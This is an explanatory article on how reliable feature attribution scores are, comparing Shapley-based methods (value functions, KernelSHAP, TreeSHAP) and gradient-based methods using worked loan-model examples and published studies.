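# How reliable feature attribution scores are as measures of feature importance, including scores weighted by cost

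## What is a feature attribution, and what could "important" mean?

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, or features. Features can be the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text. Each feature gets one score, which people read as a measure of how much that feature mattered. They want this measure because many accurate models, including deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated to follow by inspection.

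Many of the scores in use come from two families of methods. Shapley-based methods, best known through the SHAP software, average a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. Gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients use the model's slope, the rate at which its output changes as an input changes. Although both families have exact formulas, the word "important" has no exact meaning. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a feature-based explanation. They had a language model screen 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77% proposed a new method and 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve.

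### A loan model and its scores

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict the chance that an applicant will default. The model has three features: the yearly income that the applicant states on the form, the yearly income that the lender verifies from payslips, and the number of late payments on the applicant's record. With incomes in thousands of dollars and risk in percentage points, the model is

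$$\text{risk} = 45 - 0.25 \times \text{stated income} - 0.25 \times \text{verified income} + 5 \times \text{late payments}.$$

For an applicant whose stated and verified incomes are both 40 and who has one late payment, the model predicts 45 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 30%.

We can't say how much of that 30% comes from income without specifying what income the applicant might have had instead. The input that supplies this comparison is called the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 60 and one late payment. The model predicts 20% for that applicant, which leaves 10 points to explain. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley formula with a single baseline both give each feature its weight times the difference between its input and baseline values. Stated income gets −0.25 × (40 − 60) = +5 points, verified income also gets +5, and late payments get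 5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

The scores add up to the 10-point gap. This property is completeness, or efficiency in writing on Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that aim at it, write it as

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $f$ the model, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. Completeness is a bookkeeping check on the total. Scores of +50, −40 and 0 would pass it too.

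A different baseline gives different scores for the same prediction. Suppose the baseline is instead an approved applicant who earns 50 and has no late payments. The model also predicts 20% for this person, so the gap is still 10 points, but it now splits into +2.5, +2.5 and +5. The score for late payments has risen from zero to +5, the largest of the three. Credit practice uses such comparisons. For example, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares an applicant with real applicants who passed and averages the scores over them.

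The scores so far are local, meaning each concerns one prediction, and signed, meaning a plus or minus shows whether the feature is credited with raising or lowering the output. A global score summarises a feature's local scores over many predictions. Simple averaging works badly here because positive and negative scores cancel. With the average applicant as the baseline, three applicants with zero, one and two late payments get scores of −5, 0 and +5 for that feature, which average to zero. The usual global ranking therefore uses the mean absolute score, which ignores the signs and is about 3.3 in this example. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) ranks the features of a credit-risk model this way over 100 test cases, and the top five account for 67.4% of the total.

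### Five questions that share a word

A person who calls a feature important may have any of five questions in mind, and the answers differ for the loan model. The table assumes that every applicant's stated income matches their verified income. Income averages 60 with a standard deviation of 12. Late payments average 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to income. The model's formula gives the true default rate. Stated income is free, a payslip check costs $20, and a payment record costs $2.

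| Question | Stated income | Verified income | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prediction change if this input changes slightly? (points per standard deviation) | −3 | −3 | +5 |
| How much of the gap from the average applicant goes to it? (points, for the applicant above) | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Does it help predict who defaults? (rise in mean squared error if the lender drops it and refits the model) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
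| Does it cause default? | no | yes | no |
| Is it worth its cost? | yes, it is free | no | depends on the value of accuracy |

**Sensitivity.** Late payments are more important in this sense, since one more adds 5 points to the prediction. The comparison needs a common step, such as one standard deviation, because a raw slope depends on units. If the lender recorded income in dollars, the weight of 0.25 would shrink to 0.00025 without changing any prediction. In a model with curves or thresholds, the slope also varies from one input to another, so a zero slope at one input doesn't mean that the output never depends on the feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these two claims, and defines several kinds of importance by what it would mean for a feature to have none.

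**Credit for the gap.** SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute each input's share of the gap between the applicant's prediction and the baseline prediction. Late payments get zero because the applicant has as many as the baseline does. That zero is correct, even if the prediction is more sensitive to late payments than to any other input.

**Help in predicting the true outcome.** The subject has changed at this point, from the model's output to what borrowers actually do. Raskutti and colleagues measure a feature's predictive value as

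$$R^*_{-j} - R^*,$$

the lowest average error that a class of models can reach without feature $j$, minus the lowest it can reach with it. For either income column the difference is zero: the lender can drop one, double the weight on the other and predict exactly as well. Dropping both would raise the mean squared error by 36, more than the loss of late payments would. One of the paper's own examples has the same form, a linear model with two identical inputs in which each input moves the output and neither adds information to the other.

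A feature's predictive value can mean its association with the outcome or what it adds once the other features are available. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, substances in the body that may indicate a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or whether measuring one of them is necessary once the others are available. Neither answer implies the other. Stated income is strongly associated with default but unnecessary once verified income is available. A feature can also be necessary without being associated with the outcome on its own. If an outcome occurs exactly when two independent coin flips differ, each flip alone is useless for prediction, but the two together predict the outcome perfectly.

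A model can also depend on a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with a random outcome, two identical features unrelated to it, and a model that subtracts one feature from the other. The model always outputs zero on the original data, but shuffling one feature raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3. A test based on shuffling therefore gives that feature a positive importance score even though it has no association with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues also note that global summaries of SHAP values, which average many local scores, use only the model's predictions and never the true outcomes.

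A feature can be important in the sense of **causing the outcome**, meaning that changing the feature would change the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues count a feature as causally irrelevant when $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = x))$, the distribution of the outcome $Y$ after an intervention sets the feature to $x$, is the same for every $x$. If earnings affect repayment, verified income has a causal role, since a pay rise makes default less likely. The income figure on the application form has no causal role, because an applicant who enters a higher figure gets a lower predicted risk but is no more likely to repay. Suppose also that late payments are a symptom of careless budgeting, which also leads to default. Erasing the late payments from the record would not change the budgeting, so it would not make default less likely.

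So verified income is a cause but adds nothing to the prediction, while late payments add a good deal to the prediction without being a cause. Confusing predictive value with causation is common, and Sarpong and Commey collect examples from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. The documentation of *xplainfi* (2026), a software package that measures importance by loss of accuracy, includes a similar warning that importance in that sense does not imply a causal effect.

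**"Important" could mean worth the cost.** Every feature has an acquisition cost, which is the money, time or effort needed to obtain its value. This cost can be high in medical diagnostics and biological experiments, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) gives that as one reason to build models with fewer features. For the lender, the payslip check costs $20 and improves no prediction. Yet verified income has a score of +5, so its cost-normalised score, the score divided by the cost, is still positive. Whether late payments are worth $2 depends on how much a more accurate prediction earns the lender, which the scores don't include. Stated income may also match verified income only because applicants know that the lender checks. In that case the check has a value that can't be calculated from the existing data.

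Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these answers coincide under certain conditions. If someone assigns a feature's values at random, as in a clinical trial, the feature has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect. If the outcome is an exact function of the features, no feature is predictable from the rest and the function is reasonably smooth, then the features that the function doesn't depend on are exactly those that add no information. Loan data meet neither set of conditions, because nobody assigns incomes at random, the features partly predict one another, and two applicants with identical data can have different outcomes.

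### What "reliable" means

A score is reliable for a stated question if it is a correct answer to that question and does not change for irrelevant reasons. Both conditions are necessary because, as Raskutti and colleagues observe, a conclusion about importance can be perfectly stable but concern the wrong kind of relevance, or concern the right kind but vary from one finite sample to the next.

Which reasons are irrelevant depends on the question. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½ against a baseline of (0, 0), but scores of 0 and 1 against a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct, because each baseline makes a different comparison. If the ranking changed between two runs of the same program with the same baseline, method and other settings, that would be instability in the ordinary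 sense. A common cause is that many methods estimate their scores from random samples.

Retraining is harder to classify. Say the lender fits the model again and gets

$$\text{risk} = 45 - 0.5 \times \text{stated income} + 5 \times \text{late payments}.$$

Since the two incomes always agree, no applicant's prediction changes. But the original applicant's scores, measured against the average applicant, change from +5, +5 and 0 to +10, 0 and 0. The new scores are right for someone who wants to know how this particular formula works, but for someone who wants to know what about the applicant raises the risk, the scores have changed even though nothing relevant has. Such situations are common. Vidal and Ferry stress that many real prediction tasks have no single best model, only several models that have nearly the same accuracy and use different features.

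The five questions also differ in what we need to check an answer. Sensitivity and credit for the gap depend on the model and the baseline, so in principle anyone with access to both can compute them. Checking predictive value requires data on true outcomes. Checking causation requires an experiment, or assumptions that stand in for one, and the cost question requires prices.

Faithfulness is the agreement between the scores and what the model does under a stated test, and it covers only part of this. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it usually necessary but seldom sufficient. They describe a heat map over a mammogram that correctly highlights a lesion a radiologist has already found. The map may be entirely faithful to the model and still contain nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

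### Where people use the scores, and what errors cost

Credit decisions are a natural use for attributions, because applicants want reasons and regulators want to see those reasons. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the limited explainability of complex models as a significant problem for financial institutions and regulators, especially in critical business applications. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP and LIME are the two most studied methods in credit scoring research. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case.

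A lender can use attribution scores to choose the reasons it gives for refusing credit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* treats the group of characteristics with the largest average score as the leading candidate. If that score is wrong, the applicant gets the wrong reason and may spend a long time trying to change something that made no difference. A correct score can also mislead an applicant who takes it as advice. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a conversational system that helps people read explanations of their credit scores, addresses this with separate charts for what affected the current credit score and how it would respond to a change in a single factor. The instructions for the first chart state that it does not predict the effect of a change or represent importance across applicants.

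Sarpong and Commey warn that a clinical system can credit a feature for spurious reasons and produce explanations that look convincing but are systematically misleading. A doctor who trusts such an explanation may accept a prediction that should have been checked. If attribution scores also guide which tests to order, a hospital can pay for a redundant test or drop one that patients need.

Auditors use attributions to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as sex or ethnicity, but the answer depends on what "important" means. Raskutti and colleagues show that common fairness criteria require a protected attribute to be irrelevant in different senses. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of predictions. If a model has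 no column for sex, sex gets no attribution score, but the model can still violate demographic parity through other columns that vary with sex, and an auditor who looked only at the scores would miss the violation.

People often choose and check explanation methods less carefully than these stakes would suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of these methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, reported by 70.6% of respondents across 16 techniques. When choosing a method, 52.9% were guided by ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% by rigorous research backing. Among the respondents, 44.1% had difficulty because they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% either never evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Asked whether the methods had helped, 44.1% said significantly and another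 32.4% said moderately. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to reply, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge.

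## How do Shapley-based methods turn a prediction into scores?

Shapley-based methods treat a prediction as the payoff of a cooperative game in which the features are the players. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published a rule for dividing such a payoff in 1953. The rule requires a number $v(S)$ for every group of players $S$, or coalition: the amount that this group could earn without the others. In a game with $d$ players, who together form the set $D$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

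$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the amount that player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula is therefore equivalent to revealing the features one at a time in every possible ordering, recording how much the output changes at each step, and averaging each feature's changes over all the orderings.

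The averaging matters because a feature's contribution usually depends on which features were added before it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses the example of the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 216 at the input (5, 1). If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 125 and $x_2$ contributes 91. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes 1 and $x_1$ contributes 215. The averages are 170 for $x_1$ and 46 for $x_2$.

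### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

The usual argument for this rule is that no other rule satisfies four requirements, or axioms:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game's payoffs are the sum of two other games' payoffs, its scores are the sum of their scores.

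All four axioms are needed to single out the Shapley value. For example, a rule that always reveals the features in one fixed order satisfies efficiency, dummy and additivity, but it breaks symmetry because a feature's score depends on its position in the order.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and brought the theorem into mainstream machine learning. Lundberg and Lee restated the axioms as local accuracy (the scores add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its score must not fall). They claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties and that symmetry is redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample using a product of three features. Scoring the features by adding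 them in a fixed order satisfies all three properties but gives nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last. The theorem therefore needs symmetry, which is an easy assumption to accept.

A more serious problem is that the theorem takes $v$ as given. Every coalition in a game has a payoff, but a model has outputs only for complete inputs. The lender's formula, for example, can't produce a risk for an applicant who has an income but no entry for late payments. Someone has to choose a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known, and this rule is the value function. Each value function gives exactly one set of Shapley values, but different value functions give different sets. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any particular method.

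To fix this, they state the axioms as properties of the model instead of the game, and they add two requirements to the standard list. Changing a feature's units or zero point, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its score. And if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. The only method that meets the whole list is the Shapley value with a single baseline. This result depends on the list, and they also show that replacing the second added requirement with a different one makes Integrated Gradients the only method left.

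### Three ways to remove a feature

Most methods use one of three value functions. In the notation here, $x_S$ is the input's values on the known features and $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.

Single-baseline removal copies the missing values from the baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal removal draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the output:

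$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional removal averages only over cases that match the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

A small example shows how they differ. Let the model be $f = 10x_1$, and let the data contain a second feature, $x_2$, that always equals $x_1$. Both are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the input is (1, 1). The example is from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), except for the factor of 10.

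| Removal | Nothing known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | (10, 0) |
| Marginal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | (5, 0) |
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (2.5, 2.5) |

The value functions differ most when only $x_2$ is known. Under marginal removal, $x_1$ still has a 50% chance of being 1, so the average output is 5. Under conditional removal, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 10. Each feature therefore adds 5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 2.5.

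The single-baseline scores add up to 10 because they compare the prediction with that for an input of (0, 0), while the others add up to 5 because they compare it with the average case. Marginal scores are the average of the single-baseline scores over all the baselines in the data. Here, half the cases are (0, 0), which gives scores of (10, 0), and half are (1, 1), which gives (0, 0), so the marginal scores are (5, 0). For this reason, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a SHAP score as explaining a prediction in contrast to a set of background cases.

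**Marginal removal runs the model on inputs that never occur.** To compute the entry for "only $x_2$ known", the method feeds the model the input (0, 1), although the two features always agree. This does no harm when the model is $10x_1$. But a second model, $50x_1 - 40x_2$, gives the same prediction in every case that can occur, and its marginal scores are (25, −20) instead of (5, 0). The difference comes entirely from the models' behaviour on impossible inputs, where no training data constrained them.

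**Conditional removal credits a feature that the model never uses.** The score of 2.5 for $x_2$ is still consistent with the dummy axiom, as Janzing and colleagues explain, because the axiom applies to the value function, which depends on whether $x_2$ is known even though the model ignores it. On the other hand, conditional removal gives the same scores, (2.5, 2.5), for both $10x_1$ and $50x_1 - 40x_2$, since the scores depend only on predictions for cases that can occur.

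### What copies do to the other scores

Under conditional removal, a copy of a feature takes credit from the original and can also change a third feature's score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives formulas for these effects. For example, suppose a model is $12AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the scores sum to 9, and $A$ and $B$ get 4.5 each. If $C$, a copy of $B$, is added to the list of features, $B$ and $C$ get 2 each, and $A$ rises to 5.

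The predictions are unchanged, but $A$ has gone from a tie to a clear lead, and the two copies' scores add up to 4 rather than 4.5. Adding the copies' scores therefore doesn't recover the original score. The scores depend on which columns the analyst lists as features. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason alone, if one of them included a harmless-looking column that duplicates a sensitive one.

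One proposal uses causal knowledge to break the tie. If $C$ is known to be a consequence of $B$, the method averages only over orders in which $B$ comes before $C$, and $C$ gets a score of zero. The method then no longer satisfies the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that its scores depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

### Which removal is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent, which turns the calculation into marginal removal. Other researchers tried to improve this approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that it needed no improvement, because SHAP should have been defined with marginal removal in the first place.

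They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. However income and late payments are related in the world, inside the program each entry is a cause of the output. To measure the effect of a cause, one sets it to a value and leaves the other causes at their usual distribution. This is marginal removal, which requires no knowledge of how the real features influence one another.

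They also report tests on simulated data and smartphone sensor data in which marginal scores had smaller errors than conditional ones. These tests add little evidence, because the models were linear and the "true" contribution of a feature was defined as its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal removal gives for a linear model. Conditional scores could match that standard only if the features were unrelated.

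Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional removal on similar grounds. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor who saw such a score for a prohibited feature could wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it. They prefer a single baseline, partly because the user can choose it to suit the purpose. For example, if the baseline has the same age as an applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

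Critics of marginal removal object to the impossible inputs it creates. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with an engineered feature that is always the product of two others. Almost any random replacement value breaks that relationship, so the explanation depends on the model's outputs for cases unlike anything in the training data. They also cite a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues that people can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. Sarpong and Commey summarise a related complaint from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who support conditional removal, that marginal removal can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. The scores of 25 and −20 above are an example.

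Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal removal a catch-22, since conditional removal requires a separate model of how the features relate and marginal removal requires the prediction model to extrapolate. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including both Lundberg and Lee, take a more conciliatory view. They argue that marginal scores are true to the model, conditional scores are true to the data, and the right choice depends on the application. To show the difference, they used data from a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass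 index no credit, while conditional removal gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used.

Chen and colleagues then tested each kind of score on the task it should suit. For the first task, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by score and reset up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal scores. This result is close to guaranteed, as they partly acknowledge, because in a linear model the marginal score is the change in the prediction that such a reset produces.

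For the second task, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because the lasso had often kept a correlated gene instead of the true one. When they instead fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, marginal scores did about as well. That took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculation for conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

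Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. An applicant who wants to know which entries changed the output of the lender's formula needs marginal or single-baseline scores. Someone who wants to know how much a fact about the applicant reveals about the coming prediction needs conditional scores. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional scores are the same. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value (2023)* proposes a way to report both, by separating the model's effect from the effect of dependence between features. Impossible inputs remain a problem when explaining a flexible model with strongly correlated features. Marginal removal suits that purpose, but there is no guarantee that the model's outputs on such inputs are meaningful.

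### How much the choice matters on real data

The differences are large in practice. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) compares removal rules on a model of house prices in King County, Washington. For the same prediction about a 1,360-square-foot house, marginal removal gave floor area a score of −$97,000 and conditional removal gave it −$316,000. This is probably because small houses also differ from large ones in other ways, and conditional removal counts those differences toward floor area's score. The global rankings also changed, and of the three features the paper plots, the building's quality grade ranked first under marginal removal and floor area ranked first under conditional removal.

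To put the rules on a common scale, Xu and colleagues took 500 random pairs of houses and, for each pair, divided the difference in floor-area scores by the difference in floor area.

| Removal rule | Mean score per square foot | Time to explain one house |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of all zeros | $95 | 0.08 s |
| Baseline of average values | $149 | not given |
| TreeSHAP | $158 | 0.19 s |
| Uniform draws over each feature's range | $170 | 0.21 s |
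| Marginal, all training data | $172 | 1.83 s |
| Conditional, all training data | $234 | 1.71 s |
| Marginal, clustered summary of the data | $260 | 2.74 s |

In the last row, a few representative points replace the background data. This common shortcut is supposed to approximate the full marginal calculation, but it raised the mean by half, more than the switch from marginal to conditional removal did. In every row, the values varied so much between pairs that the standard deviation exceeded the mean, so none of these figures is a usable price per square foot. Xu and colleagues prefer their own method, which uses one similar house as the baseline, but the study has no independent measure of the right answer.

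*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing eight value functions on five risk datasets, including real card payments, and found no overall winner. One test removed features in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model became uncertain (lower is better). A baseline of zeros scored 0.11, while marginal and conditional removal both scored 0.16. Another test added features back (higher is better), and the zero baseline scored 0.88, marginal removal 0.75 and conditional removal 0.77. A variant that drew its background only from cases with particular model outputs reached 0.95 on this second test, but its feature scores were the most sensitive to small changes in the input.

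Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also showed the explanations to 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews in total. No value function reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, but conditional scores raised the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence to 1.58 times the odds with no explanation. People found the clearest explanations to be those from a version of marginal removal that draws every missing feature independently, which produces impossible inputs even more often than the ordinary version. The zero baseline, which performed best in the removal test, was among the most confusing.

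### KernelSHAP and sampling

Exact calculation is rarely practical, because $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions, which is more than a billion for 30 features. The simplest remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. In the duplicate example under conditional removal, each sampled order gives $x_1$ either 5 or 0. With 100 random orders, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25 around the true value of 2.5, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability (2023)* shows that even exact values can be non-zero for features that are logically irrelevant to a prediction.

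KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together with a regression. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The method finds one number per feature such that the value of any coalition is close to the sum of its members' numbers. The weights $k(S)$ are largest for coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the scores to add up exactly. Software either imposes this as a constraint or replaces the infinite weight with a very large number, such as the million that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP (2024)* mentions.

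The program samples coalitions in proportion to their weights, fills in the missing features from background data, averages the model's outputs for each coalition, and fits the regression. Every model output helps to estimate every score, so the method uses its samples efficiently. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, compared the regression with averaging over sampled feature orders on two decision trees, one of which used only three of 100 features, and found the regression much more accurate.

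LIME fits the same kind of additive model by switching parts of an input on and off and giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. These weights are chosen heuristically, so LIME's coefficients are generally not Shapley values and can, as Lundberg and Lee point out, violate local accuracy or consistency.

KernelSHAP's scores contain three kinds of error, one of which comes from sampling coalitions. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP (2022)* emphasises that the regression returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. With fewer coalitions, it returns an estimate that varies from run to run. The completeness check can't detect this error because the constraint makes the scores add up however few coalitions the program samples.

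The background data add a second error. Suppose that in the duplicate example the program draws 100 background cases and 56 of them are (1, 1). The estimated average prediction is then 5.6 instead of 5, and the marginal score of $x_1$ is 4.4 instead of 5. Sampling more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, and rerunning the program with the same background set reproduces it. A larger background set does reduce it but requires more computation. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background cases, explaining one prediction already takes 200,000 model outputs.

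Finally, KernelSHAP computes marginal scores, although Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as conditional. In the duplicate example, it would return (5, 0) even with unlimited samples, while the definition gives (2.5, 2.5). This difference is a bias only for someone who wants conditional scores, and more computation does not remove it.

Conditional scores are harder to estimate, because the program must estimate the distribution of the missing features for every coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging over the training cases that match the known values, the obvious approach, fails when every value in an input is unique, as is common with continuous measurements. The only match is then the input itself, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit and all features end up with equal scores, whatever the model. They could produce this result in the diabetes data by adding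 a tiny amount of noise. Accepting near matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. Packages such as *shapr (2025)* are designed to estimate conditional scores, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values (2023)* identifies the need to model these distributions as their main disadvantage compared with marginal scores.

### TreeSHAP and other shortcuts

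TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of decision trees, and it works for ensembles such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. In its original form, the algorithm follows a case down the tree, taking the case's own branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on a missing feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Because the algorithm can do this for all coalitions at once, its scores don't vary from run to run.

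The original TreeSHAP's scores still aren't exact conditional scores. Suppose a tree for the duplicate example splits only on $x_1$. When only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm averages both branches of the split and gets 5, whereas the true conditional average is 10. The resulting scores are (5, 0), the same as under marginal removal. Kumar and colleagues classify the original TreeSHAP as a conditional method but note that it can't credit a feature that is absent from the trees. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg what the algorithm assumes about the data, he answered that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", which may not resemble the real distribution.

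A second version of TreeSHAP uses marginal removal with a background dataset, and Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP software had changed accordingly. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "TreeSHAP" alone which value function produced the scores.

Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for neural networks, applies the Shapley rule layer by layer, so the axioms no longer hold for the network as a whole. For a product of three features, all equal to 1 with a baseline of zeros, each feature should get ⅓. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the network multiplies the first two features together and then multiplies the result by the third, the layer-by-layer scores are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with the second and third features instead, the scores are ½, ¼ and ¼, even though the function is the same.

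When explanations are needed within milliseconds, as in fraud detection, developers can train a separate network to predict the scores in a single step. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used such networks throughout their study and compared the predicted scores with those from a long KernelSHAP run that used the same value function. On average, the top feature was the same 90% of the time with a zero baseline, 80% with marginal removal and 63% with conditional removal.

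## How do gradient-based methods turn a prediction into scores?

Gradient-based methods start from the gradient, which lists the model's slope for each input. Developers use gradients to train neural networks, so every deep-learning library can compute them. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the inputs at once, even for an image with 10,000 pixels. This avoids the main computation in Shapley-based methods, which is running the model on many combinations of known and missing features. However, gradient-based methods need a model with useful slopes. A decision tree's output is a series of flat steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

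### The plain gradient and gradient times input

The simplest score is the slope itself:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For an image classifier, $f$ is the model's output for one class, and the scores form a heat map often called a saliency map. The plain gradient measures how sensitive $f$ is to each input feature. It uses no baseline, and its scores don't sum to any particular quantity.

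Multiplying each slope by the input's value turns it into something more like a contribution:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying each gradient of the lender's formula by its input gives scores of −10, −10 and +5 for the applicant with two incomes of 40 and one late payment. They add up to −15, the difference between the applicant's 30% risk and the 45% that the formula gives when every entry is zero. The scores usually don't add up to this difference if the model has curves or corners. The multiplication also removes the plain gradient's dependence on units.

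### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a model that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

If a model has only one input, $x$, its output might rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stay there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though $x$ is the only possible source of the output. This is called saturation, where a feature has a large effect overall but none locally. The zero still correctly measures how sensitive the output is to small changes around $x = 2$, and the plain gradient can be the better guide for predicting the effect of such changes.

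Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

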